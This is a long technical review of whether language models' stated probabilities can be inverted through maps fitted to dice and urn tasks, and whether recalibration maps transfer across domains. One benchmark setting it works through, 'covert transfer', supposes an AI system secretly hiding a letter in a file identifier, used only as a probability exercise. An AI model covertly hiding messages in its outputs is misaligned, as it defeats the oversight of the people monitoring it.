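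It is impressive that the inverted map recovered the right answer, but it is hard to accept that it recovered a belief. Normal funding and elevated volatility both match the prompt's definition of a weakening market, so the model probably gave those two facts too much weight. The map had learned from other scenarios how to compensate for such errors.

When researchers infer the curve from choices, its shape can also reflect randomness in those choices. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* estimates how people distort percentages that describe a source's reliability. Its model has one parameter for the distortion and another for how consistently people choose the better option, and the two can't be estimated separately from the data. With the consistency parameter fixed at 1, people seemed to exaggerate the differences between percentages. If its true value were above a threshold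 of about 1.7 to 3, depending on the experiment, the same choices would imply that people compressed those differences.

One check is to vary the difficulty of the fitting items while holding the chance constant. The chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls in 100 is 0.70, which is also the answer to the four-ball problem above. If a model gives 0.64 for the first and 0.80 for the second, a distortion in reporting alone can't explain the gap.

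### Different beliefs must give different reports

A map can be inverted only if no two beliefs lead to the same report. Rounding breaks this condition. Suppose a model with a reporting slope of 0.7 rounds to the nearest multiple of five. It reports 95% whenever the unrounded number is between 0.925 and 0.975, which corresponds to beliefs from 0.973 to 0.995. The inverse returns 0.985 for all of them. Across this range, the believed chance of being wrong falls from 2.7% to 0.5%, and no inverse can recover that fivefold difference. The loss is smaller in the middle of the scale, where a reported 50% covers beliefs from 0.46 to 0.54, but models more often report numbers near the top. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 reports 95 more often than any other number.

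Repeating the question helps only if the answers vary. A model that answers 90% half the time and 95% otherwise is probably less confident than one that always answers 95%. But if two different beliefs both produce 95% every time, averaging the answers cannot distinguish them.

A fitted curve always returns a number, which makes the problem easy to miss. Dixon gives an example in which two cases produce the same observation, but one has a target of 0.40 and the other a target of 0.50. The fitted map returns about 0.45 for both. It may predict well on average, but it is wrong in both cases. Dixon therefore distinguishes a predictive inverse from a structural one, which recovers the target exactly.

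The worst case is a measurement that responds to the strength of the evidence but not to its direction. Log-odds of 0.8 and −0.8 (probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31) then produce the same readings. A classical result in statistics implies that any estimation method has an average error of at least 0.4 in log-odds for one of the two, however much data it uses. The only remedy is a different measurement, such as a new prompt or a finer grouping of phrases.

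Information can also disappear before the report. In the bounded log-odds model of Zhang and colleagues, the mind stores log-odds on a scale of limited range and records any value beyond a limit as the limit itself. If the upper limit were 3, chances of 0.96 and 0.999 would be stored as the same value, apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this model against 11 variants on lottery choices and on judgments about the share of black or white dots in a display, and it fitted best in both. A person with such a scale has no separate beliefs about the two chances, so there is no lost belief to recover. But a researcher who fits a map to the true chances would go wrong beyond the limits, because quite different chances produce the same report.

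### Inversion magnifies noise

Dividing by 0.7 enlarges any noise in the log-odds of a report by 43%. Suppose a model's repeated answers to one question typically fall between 0.43 and 0.57. After inversion, they run from 0.40 to 0.60. The variance has doubled, so the researcher needs about twice as many answers to reach the original precision. Uncertainty about the slope, g_d, adds further error. If the dice data are consistent with any slope from 0.6 to 0.8, a stated 0.82 could correspond to a belief anywhere from 0.87 to 0.93.

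Dixon's paper gives general conditions under which such magnification makes an inverse useless. An observation kernel gives, for each prompt, the probabilities of what a researcher can observe, in this case phrases grouped by meaning. The target is the correct probability of each state, and the mathematics would be the same if the target were a belief. Dixon measures the stability of the inverse with the inverse modulus, ω(ε), which is the largest distance between two targets whose observations differ by no more than ε. If ω(0) is zero, no two targets share an observation, so the target is identified. The inverse is stable only if ω(ε) also shrinks to zero as ε does.

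A map can pass the first test and still be nearly useless in practice. When both distances are measured in log-odds, ω(ε) for a linear-in-log-odds map is ε/g, where g is the slope. Dixon compares maps with slopes of 1 and 0.05, both of which are one-to-one. With a slope of 1, a change of 0.01 in an observed probability near the middle shifts the recovered log-odds by about 0.04. With a slope of 0.05, it shifts them by about 0.8, so observing 0.51 instead of 0.50 would give a recovered probability of 0.69.

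Quadrupling the number of observations halves the error due to noise. In one of Dixon's simulations, cutting the observations from 400 to 100 roughly doubled the typical error, from 0.165 to 0.327. Weakening the link between target and observation to about a quarter of its strength raised the error to 0.503, even with 400 observations. A shift caused by the wording of the prompt produced a steady bias, which repetition cannot remove. Dixon largely eliminated this bias with a correction set before the test.

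Dixon's main theorem combines these problems in a single range of possible targets. Let a be the largest error in the fitted map, b the largest error from noise in a new answer, and δ the spread of full observations consistent with an incomplete or rounded record. If the bounds a and b each hold with a probability of 97.5%, the range contains the true target with a probability of at least 95%, and when both hold its width is at most

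ω(4a + 2b + δ)

Dixon calls such a range honest because the guarantee covers every case in a class declared beforehand, not just the typical ones.

The theorem applies to the rounded reports above. If the reporting slope is 0.7 and a and b are both 0.05 in log-odds, the range includes every belief whose predicted report is within 0.10 log-odds of a number that rounds to the stated one. A stated 50% gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57, and a stated 95% gives 0.969 to 0.995. These ranges reflect the uncertainty better than the single values 0.50 and 0.985, but they depend on the map being right for the questions being asked.

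An inverse can be accurate on average and still be unstable, because it may be very steep in places. Dixon therefore puts a confidence interval around the steepest slope of the fitted inverse and compares it with a limit, normally 1. An estimate of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05 passes, while 0.98 with the same margin is "unresolved". Dixon also cites a classical result showing that no method can eliminate unresolved cases for slopes very close to the limit. A dice map with a slope of 0.7 has an inverse with a slope of 1.43 everywhere, so it would fail at a limit of 1, as would any map that pulls reports towards the middle. Anyone inverting such a map has to accept some magnification and should decide in advance how much.

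An inverted map can work even when it is rather sensitive to errors. For both OpenAI models in Dixon's market study, the condition number, which measures how much inversion can magnify relative errors, was near 20. The map still reduced the average error on held-out scenarios by more than three-quarters.

### The mix of questions must not change the curve

So far we have assumed that the reporting map is a fixed property of the model or person. A Bayesian account of human judgment gives a reason to doubt this. On this account, people have only a noisy impression of any probability, and they improve it by considering which probabilities are common.

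The calculation is easiest in log-odds. Let x be the log-odds that the evidence supports, and let the impression be x plus noise with variance σ². Suppose also that the person expects values of x to vary around μ with variance τ². If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is a weighted average of the impression and μ, in which the impression has the weight

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Averaged over the noise, the estimate is λx + (1 − λ)μ, a linear-in-log-odds map with slope λ and constant (1 − λ)μ. The slope falls when impressions are noisier or when the person expects the questions to be more alike.

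One person answers sincerely in two settings, and their impressions are equally precise in both, with a noise variance of 0.6. The dice questions range widely around even odds, so μ = 0 and τ² = 1.4, which gives a slope of 0.7 and no constant. In the second setting, the person forecasts mostly unlikely events with similar probabilities, so μ = −1 (a probability of 0.27) and τ² = 0.6, which gives a slope of 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. Evidence that supports a probability of 0.90 leads to an answer of 0.82 in the dice setting and 0.65 in the forecasting setting. Inverting the dice map turns the forecasting answer of 0.65 into 0.70 rather than the 0.90 that the evidence supports.

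Experiments confirm that curves change with the mix of questions. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, asked people to value lotteries that paid $25 with some probability. One group was used to intermediate probabilities and the other to extreme ones. When the probability of winning was intermediate, each additional percentage point raised the first group's valuation by $0.30 and the second's by $0.18. A point adds $0.25 to the expected payout, so if we ignore the curvature of utility, the first group exaggerated differences in probability (a slope of 1.2) and the second compressed them (0.72). After fifteen trials, the two groups already had different expectations about the next lottery.

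*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* reports a similar effect without money. Twenty-six people estimated the proportion of dots of one colour. The true proportions clustered around two values, one on each side of 0.50, and the estimates shifted towards the nearer cluster. A straight line in log-odds cannot reproduce this pattern, because such a line crosses the diagonal only once.

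The two papers disagree about the mechanism. Frydman and Jin argue that people come to perceive common probabilities more precisely. In the dot experiment, the fitted expectations followed the new mix of probabilities, but precision was still highest near 0 and 1, as usual. If precision had followed the mix, that model would have predicted estimates pushed away from the clusters. The disagreement matters little for inversion, because the curve depends on the questions used to fit it under either mechanism.

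Differences in noise are also a problem. According to *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, the bounded log-odds model predicts a shallower slope when people are less certain of the proportion they have seen. If certainty varies between questions, so does the slope, and a single map will correct some answers too much and others too little.

Recent experience can change the curve even when the questions stay the same. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, one group of novices practised alongside an AI that gave cautious probabilities, then judged new blood cells without it. Their average slope from stated probability to outcome rose from 0.29 to 0.55. With the intercept included, the true frequency behind a stated 0.90 rose from about 0.68 to about 0.77. Refitting the map corrects for such a change if people make all their probabilities less extreme by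 the same rule, but not if they become more cautious about some images than others.

In the forecasting example, the person's belief is 0.65, but even an inverse with exactly the right slope and constant would return 0.90. This also strengthens the earlier doubt about Enke and Graeber's bag experiment.

These experiments tested people. A language model that gets each question in a fresh session has no recent mix to adapt to, but it may have learned from its training text that most forecast questions resolve "no", which would act like a low μ. The noise is likely to differ too. A capable model can calculate the chance of rolling a six exactly, so σ² is close to zero and the dice curve is nearly diagonal. Its estimate of next year's inflation is much less certain, and any shrinkage there would not show up in the dice answers.

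## Whether models treat known chances and missing knowledge alike

A person might say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and also that there is a 50% chance the thousandth digit of pi is even, although mathematicians calculated that digit long ago. The first figure describes chance, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and the second describes a lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Economists draw much the same distinction between risk and ambiguity, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces back to at least Frank Knight's work of 1921.

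Most questions involve both chance and missing knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin you have just been handed. You don't know whether it is biased, and even if you did, you couldn't predict the next toss. You could learn about the bias by tossing the coin more, but each toss would be as random as before. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state, however, could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the same toss can therefore count as chance or as missing knowledge, depending on what the analysis takes as given.

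For a single forecast, a probability of 0.50 means the same whichever way one arrived at it. The difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated probability of heads is 0.50 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. If the next toss comes up heads, the first estimate rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. For a coin that is certainly fair, the probability stays at 0.50. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is its current answer, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. Inverting a reporting map can at best recover the content, not the weight.

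### From stated chances to open questions

To decide what a fitted map measures, it helps to ask how much the prompt provides and how much the model has to supply.

| Task | Example | What a fitted curve measures |
|---|---|---|
| A chance stated in the prompt | A machine pays out 70% of the time | Reporting |
| Counts to divide | 21 of the 30 balls in an urn are red | Reporting and arithmetic |
| Evidence to combine | Someone secretly picks one of two urns and draws three blue balls and a red one | The above, plus errors in weighing the evidence |
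| A hidden process to learn from examples | 25 companies, some of which defaulted, and a new one to judge | The above, plus errors in learning how the process works |
| An open question | Whether a real company will default next year | Only agreement with outcomes, since there is no exact probability to fit |

Sys1Cal-v1, the problem set behind Jev's map, covers the first three rows. Reasoning errors and reporting habits combine into a single slope, so if the slope stayed the same from the first row to the fourth, that would be good evidence for the reporting view. If the slope changes, a map from the first row can't correct any distortion that the later rows add.

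The first row can be misleading on its own. When *Sparks of Rationality* gave Qwen3-4B lotteries with stated chances, the model's choices implied almost no distortion, so inverting the fitted curve would change very little. Yet the same model strongly favoured the known urn when choosing between Ellsberg's two urns. This pattern fits the human source functions but not a single curve.

### What a coin estimate is worth

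The coin study is closer to the question because the models gave estimates rather than making choices. Li, Wu and colleagues gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same information about a coin in different forms. Some prompts contained a record of the tosses in order, some a summary with only the counts, some a probability reported by a source, and some an instruction to assume a probability. The models then estimated either the number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal reasoner would treat a record and its summary as the same evidence and give matching answers to both questions.

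In the three smallest models, the form of the evidence affected even the content. When asked about the next toss, these models gave probabilities that rose with the proportion of heads. On the ordinary probability scale, the slope was 0.93 to 1.02 when they saw a summary, but only 0.43 to 0.66 when they saw a record of 64 tosses. Suppose a model has a slope of 1 for summaries and 0.5 for records, and states 0.50 in both cases when half the tosses are heads. If 48 of the 64 tosses were heads, it would state 0.75 after the summary and about 0.63 after the record. A researcher who fitted a map on summaries would find nothing to correct and would leave the 0.63 unchanged.

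Reporting is unlikely to be the cause, because the record and the summary end in the same question. Qwen3-8B's answers tracked the records much more closely after it wrote out a count of the heads, with a slope of 0.96 on the question about a hundred tosses. The smaller models apparently had trouble turning a list into a proportion, a problem that falls in a later row of the table than reporting.

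To measure weight, Li and colleagues added 16 new tosses, of which either 25% or 75% were heads. They then estimated how strongly the new answer depended on the old proportion of heads (a slope a) and on the new one (a slope S). The weight is

w = 16 · a / S

For an ideal reasoner who has already seen 64 tosses, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. A reporting habit that multiplies every answer's distance from the middle by 0.7 reduces a to 0.55 and S to 0.14 but leaves the weight at 64. So a wrong weight is evidence of an error that a simple reporting map could neither cause nor correct.

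The errors were large. The table shows what 64 tosses were worth in four of the models.

| Model | Hundred tosses: record | Hundred tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64 on average. The errors also had no consistent direction, so multiplying every weight by the same constant would not remove them.

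The instructed probabilities give the most direct evidence on whether models distinguish chance from ignorance. A model told to assume a probability should keep it whatever the new tosses show. Every model did so when asked about a hundred tosses, but when asked about the next toss, four of the six models run locally changed their answers, as if the instructed probability were an estimate from limited data. So the models do respond differently to a fixed chance and an estimated one, but in several of them the difference depends on how the question is asked.

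Li and colleagues suggest that the models recompute the amount of evidence behind an answer from the text each time instead of storing it. In an experiment that supports this, they changed the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models so that each gave the answer a different record of tosses would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place.

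Reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning first, they noted the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then weighted 64 tosses as if they were between 58 and 67, whether the tosses were given as a summary or as a record. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came near 64 for both. GPT-6 Sol still gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of its record. This success may not extend to open questions, such as a forecast about inflation, where there are no such counts to write down.

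### Combining a prior with new evidence

A different way to study the third row is to let a model state its probabilities, show it some evidence and ask again. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, did this with 4,975 problems from four sets of exam-style questions, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other models. The evidence consisted of scores for the candidate answers from an outside source, such as a program that checks solutions. They fitted

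log q′(i) = α · (log q(i) + log b(i)) + c

where q(i) and q′(i) are the probabilities of answer i before and after the evidence, and b(i) is its share of the evidence. Bayes' rule has α = 1. The pooled estimate was 1.163, so the revised probabilities were somewhat too extreme. With two possible answers, a prior of 0.60 and evidence of 0.70 in favour of the same answer should give 0.78, and a slope of 1.163 gives 0.81.

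The slope varied by question set, from 1.05 on MMLU-Pro to 1.26 on ARC-Challenge, and it varied more with the prompt. In a separate analysis of related prompts, the median slope fell from 0.84 to 0.54 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.77 to 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4. These four medians are below 1, while the pooled slope is above 1, so even the direction of the distortion depends on the conditions. Farmer and colleagues therefore describe α as a summary of each condition and say that no single value fits them all.

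Part of the variation comes from the evidence, because the researchers had to convert raw scores into weights. A different conversion changes α even if the model's answers stay the same, so it is hard to attribute 1.163 to the models alone.

A reporting habit would not produce this equation either. Suppose a model updates its beliefs perfectly but reports their log-odds multiplied by g. For a question with two possible answers, its belief has log-odds of x before the evidence, and the evidence adds e. The model first reports g · x, then g · (x + e). The second report equals the first plus g · e, so the earlier report should have a coefficient of 1 and only the evidence should have a coefficient of g. Using a single α for both terms mixes these two coefficients. Farmer and colleagues tried separate coefficients, but these were less stable across prompts and types of evidence. That test would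 be much more informative with evidence of exactly known strength, such as draws from a described urn.

Wording also affects how much models update on new information. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models judged how likely a statement was before and after reading a further sentence. For instance, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 model configurations, the probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Introducing the same sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations.

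Discounting hearsay is sensible, and Jhang makes no claim about how large the updates should be. The effect of the answer format is harder to justify. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the ends of the scale less common in every configuration, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The format contains no evidence about the statement, so this looks like an effect on reporting. A map fitted on single answers would have to be refitted for the five-estimate format.

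### Learning a hidden process

*ProbabilityBench*, which supplied the memo about the healthcare company, covers the fourth row. For each of its three settings, Dai and colleagues wrote a rule that decides the outcome from a set of underlying facts. The memo leaves out some of these facts, so many combinations of facts fit it. The exact probability is the total probability of the combinations that fit the memo and lead to the outcome, divided by the total probability of all the combinations that fit the memo.

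In the peer review setting, the rule adds up scores for qualities such as novelty and clarity, with weights that depend on the type of paper. The paper must score at least 11.5 in total and have no serious flaw. In the credit risk setting, a company defaults if its resources fall short of its obligations. Both rules include a random adjustment that does not appear in any memo.

The covert transfer setting is simple enough to work through. An AI system may have hidden a secret letter in a 16-letter file identifier, and it does so half the time. The type of report determines the position of the secret letter. The memo gives the identifier and narrows the secret letter down to a range of m letters, but it doesn't explain the rule about positions. If the system hid the letter, the identifier is certain to have a letter from the range in the right position. If it didn't, this happens by accident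 with a probability of m/26. Whenever the letter in that position is in the range, the exact probability that the system hid it is therefore

26 / (26 + m)

With a range of eight letters this is 0.765. If the letter is outside the range, the probability is zero.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and asked for probabilities on 900 new cases in each setting. Half of the models return probabilities directly, like Jev, and half are ordinary language models. They scored the answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the stated probability is exact and grows as it moves away from the exact value. Stating 0.30 for the healthcare company, whose exact chance of default is 0.123, gives a divergence of 0.09.

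For comparison, the table includes the divergence of a forecaster who ignores the memos and always states the overall frequency of the outcome. That divergence follows from the benchmark's published frequencies and entropies.

| Setting | Frequency of the outcome | Divergence from always stating it | Most accurate of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.241 | 0.36 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
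| Covert transfer | 0.500 | 0.47 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Credit risk | 0.211 | 0.30 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Dai and colleagues gave Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna between 0 and 50 examples, and more examples did not always help. In peer review, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.203, but Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411, which is worse than ignoring the memos. Both models improved in credit risk. In covert transfer, Jev hardly changed and Luna did best with no examples. Luna's results varied a good deal between samples of cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, if examples improve a model's probabilities in one setting and worsen them in another, its errors can't all come from a fixed distortion in how it reports them.

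These tasks lie between dice and open questions. They have exact probabilities to fit a curve to, as dice do, but the model has to work out what matters, as it does in forecasting, and can draw on what it already knows about companies or reviewers. This makes the benchmark a more realistic place to fit the curve, but the curve then also reflects the model's missing knowledge. When the relevant letter is outside the range, the exact probability is zero, yet a model that doesn't know which position matters would be rash to state zero. A curve fitted to the exact probabilities would treat this reasonable caution as a distortion, and applying its inverse to a forecast would remove similar caution there.

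It is not yet known whether errors in one setting predict errors in another. The benchmark ranks models separately in each setting, and the order at the top changes. But a divergence score doesn't show the direction of the errors, since answers that are too extreme or too cautious can get the same score. Dai and colleagues did not fit a curve in one setting and apply it in another, though this would be easy to do with their materials. One could fit a curve to a model's answers about peer review, use its inverse to correct the model's answers about credit risk, and check whether the corrected answers are closer to the exact probabilities. Failure would be strong evidence against transfer to elections, but success would be less conclusive because the two settings have a similar design.

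*OpenEstimate* is closer to the last row. It asks six frontier models for probability distributions over quantities from real-world data, and finds that these are about as useful as five samples from the data, so they contain some information but not much. The models' accuracy and confidence were only weakly related in every case, and a map from stated probability to belief can't correct that.

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) looked for patterns of activity inside models that predict whether an answer will be correct. It found several, nearly independent of one another, each of which works best for particular kinds of data and task. This makes it less safe to assume that models use the same signal for an urn and an uncertain fact. It doesn't rule out a common reporting map, because a model could still combine the patterns into one number before reporting it.

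### Training on known distributions

Training a model on known chances might carry over to ambiguous questions, even if a map fitted on them does not. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to make models better at producing random numbers, a task GPT-4.1 did badly when it rolled a 4 every time. A typical prompt is a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. The researchers trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families.

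Two training methods worked about equally well. One teaches the model the correct probability of every possible next token, and the other has it imitate numbers drawn from the target distribution. On families of distributions not used in training, the typical distance between a model's numbers and the target distribution fell by a factor of two to four. Some of these families closely resembled the training ones, but others were quite different, such as a distribution with four separate peaks.

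The improvement carried over to some tasks in ordinary language. When asked for a random city or animal, most of the models gave more varied answers than before. In Gemma-3-27B, the first method raised the share of distinct answers from 6% to 40%. Results were mixed when the models were asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over the four positions, and the first method often made the questions unreadable to the scoring program. Performance fell most in arithmetic, where the models did clearly worse on a set of school mathematics problems.

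These results don't show that the models' confidence in their factual answers became more accurate. Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement between a model's output and a target distribution, and they explicitly distinguish this from calibration about knowledge. A model could learn to simulate fair die rolls and remain just as overconfident when answering history questions.

Even if such training did improve forecasts, that would not show that a fitted map transfers. Training can teach a model to respond differently to two questions for which it used to state the same number, whereas a map applies the same correction to both. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), training models with a proper scoring rule improved both their calibration on scientific evidence and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A strictly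 increasing map can improve calibration, but it leaves the ranking of the claims unchanged. Training that generalizes may therefore have corrected the model's reasoning, its reporting or both.

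## Whether recalibration survives a change of domain

The most direct way to test the dice method would be to fit a map to one model's answers about dice and urns, apply the inverse to the same model's forecasts, and compare the Brier scores of the raw and corrected forecasts once the events had resolved. No such study seems to have appeared, although one could easily go unnoticed in such a fast-growing literature.

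Dixon comes closest to testing this, but did not apply the map fitted on simulated markets to the commentary compiled from real market data. The possible answers also differed, with three states in the simulations and four readings (risk-on, mixed, risk-off and unsure) in the commentary. Even within the simulations, the results depended on the layout of the prompt, which is a much smaller change than going from dice to elections. When the prompt was paraphrased, the results stayed within a preset tolerance in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered these figures to 71% and 81%.

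The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from studies that fit a recalibration map to labelled outcomes in one domain, such as mathematics, and test it in another, such as reading comprehension. The slope of such a map combines errors in the model's beliefs with errors in how it reports them. Suppose the reported log-odds are g times the log-odds of the model's belief, and the log-odds of the actual frequency are k times the log-odds of the belief. The recalibration slope is then k/g. For dice, k is 1, so a g of 0.7 gives a slope of 1.43. If the model's beliefs about forecasts are overconfident, with a k of 0.5 and the same g, the right slope is 0.71. The dice map would then make the forecasts worse even if it recovered the model's beliefs exactly.

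Whether a transfer succeeds or fails therefore doesn't settle whether the reporting view is correct. But these studies show how often the error in stated probabilities stays the same when the subject changes. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that calibration often gets worse when the data shift.

### Eight domains and 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, moved recalibration maps between eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming. A small language model answered 40 questions in each domain. Other models, acting as judges, saw the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and rated its correctness from 0 to 1. The researchers treated this rating as the judge's probability that the answer was correct. In most domains, a fixed rule determined whether the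 answer was actually correct, for instance by comparing final numbers or running the code.

For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted a recalibration map on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another. The main set, shown in the table, covers eight judges, eight starting domains and seven destinations for each starting domain, which gives 448 transfers. Four larger judges added 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. A repeat of the main experiment with answers from a different small model added another 448.

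| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target domain | −0.171 | 9% |

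The percentages are less precise than they would be with 448 independent transfers, because the same eight judges and eight domains recur throughout. The 95% interval runs from 18% to 48% for borrowed Platt maps, from 2% to 26% for borrowed temperatures, and from 0% to 24% for local ones. However, the repeat experiment gave the same order, with 24%, 8% and 5%.

Borrowed temperatures helped in seven transfers out of eight, but on average they still did slightly worse than replacing every judgment with 0.50. The judges' average Brier score was 0.414 before any correction, 0.267 with borrowed temperatures and 0.243 with local ones, while a judge that always stated 0.50 would have scored 0.25. These small judges were badly overconfident in most domains, so almost any correction that pulled their answers towards the middle would have helped. It's therefore hard to take the improvement as evidence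 that they share a finely measured distortion.

The same point explains why Platt scaling did more harm. Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.50, which limits its worst mistakes. Platt scaling adds a constant, and with so few items that constant can reflect the success rate of the domain it was fitted on. In a fifth of the fits the slope fell below 0.01, so the map returned nearly the same number for every item. If 90% of the answers are right in the first domain and 30% in the second, a map that returns 0.90 for every item has a Brier score of 0.57 in the second domain.

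Borrowed recalibration helped stronger judges less and harmed them more. The four larger judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, started from an average Brier score of 0.299. Borrowed Platt maps worsened it by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from 0.232, and borrowed Platt maps worsened its score by 0.052. Platt maps fitted on 16 local labels improved it by the same amount and never did harm. This is only one capable judge, and the model is more than a year old, but the pattern is plausible because a borrowed correction has less room to improve probabilities that are already good and is more likely to make them worse.

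The judges' task also differs from forecasting because their errors came from comparing a text with a reference answer, which forecasters don't have. The study is therefore good evidence that recalibration maps can fail between fairly similar tasks, but it doesn't show how often a map fitted to dice questions would fail on elections.

A better Brier score did not ensure better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts an answer if the judge's confidence is at least 0.50 and otherwise abstains for a fixed penalty. A Platt map fitted on all the other domains pushed many scores below the threshold, so the system accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and its expected penalty rose by more than 40%.

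### Why unlabelled questions are not enough

When we apply a recalibration map fitted on dice to forecasts, we know the chances for the dice but have only the model's answers for the forecasts. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method limited to this information can guarantee calibration without further assumptions.

Suppose every question in the new domain looks the same and gets the same stated probability. In one possible world, the answer is "yes" a quarter of the time, and in another, three-quarters of the time. The labelled data from the old domain and the unlabelled data from the new one are identical in both worlds, so any recalibration method must return the same number q in both. Its calibration error is the distance from q to 0.25 in the first world and to 0.75 in the second. These values are 0.50 apart, so the error is at least 0.25 in at least one of the worlds.

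The argument also applies to beliefs. Suppose two models give identical answers about dice, with a reporting slope of 0.7, and both state 0.82 for a forecast. One believes 0.90 and compresses its forecasts as it does its dice answers, while the other believes 0.82 and reports its forecasts faithfully. A method that uses only the stated numbers gives the same estimate for both models, so it must be wrong by at least 0.04 for one of them. More dice questions would not help, since the models answer all of them identically.

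The proof shows that successful transfer depends on an assumption about how the two domains are related, not that transfer always fails. For a dice map, the assumption is that the reporting map is the same in both domains.

Importance weighting rests on a different assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift. The mix of questions changes, but a question of any given kind is as likely to have the answer "yes" as before. The researcher then gives each labelled item x the weight

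w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

where the two probabilities say how common such an item is in the new domain and in the old one. If the old domain has 80% easy questions and 20% hard ones, and the new domain has the reverse, each easy item gets a weight of 0.25 and each hard item a weight of 4. The weighted average loss on the old items then equals the expected loss in the new domain. Choosing the map that minimises one also minimises the other.

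Weighting works only if the domains overlap. If a kind of question is missing from the old domain, it gets no weight, however common it is in the new one. Afrin and Shihab first tested their method on artificial shifts that met this condition. Weighting lowered the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as the exact weights did. In the real transfers, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. A simple classifier could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly by their wording, which suggests that the domains did not overlap, at least in the features they used. Questions about dice would be just as easy to tell apart from questions about elections.

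Equal accuracy in two domains does not guarantee that a recalibration map will transfer between them. Suppose that in both domains a judge states a confidence of 0.25 for half the answers and 0.75 for the other half. In the first domain, the answers are correct at exactly those rates. In the second, the answers rated 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.50.

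In the main set, the gap in accuracy correlated at 0.25 with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling, with an interval that included zero. In the repeat experiment the correlation was 0.09. The raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target items better predicted the score after correction, but anyone with those labels would do better to fit a new temperature with them. Afrin and Shihab also derived a test that can reject a borrowed map with a guaranteed error rate. Even with 1,024 labels from each domain, it detected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded the limit.

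### Direction and size of the error

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had much more success applying Platt maps fitted on one set of questions to another. They tested five open-weight models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They fitted a map on 30% of one set, applied it to another, and had a language model rewrite each answer so that its hedging matched the corrected confidence. Averaged over the models, the calibration error of the rewritten answers fell for every pair of sets and all three measures of confidence, by 12% to 62%.

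Some recalibration maps fitted on one dataset work better on a second dataset than the second dataset's own map. When Yeh and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers, a map fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own map. They explain that mild overconfidence provides little signal for fitting a map, while strong overconfidence produces a stronger correction. This explanation requires both datasets to err in the same direction. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy on every dataset, by between 0.05 and 0.36, so the experiment did not test maps that would, on average, correct in the wrong direction.

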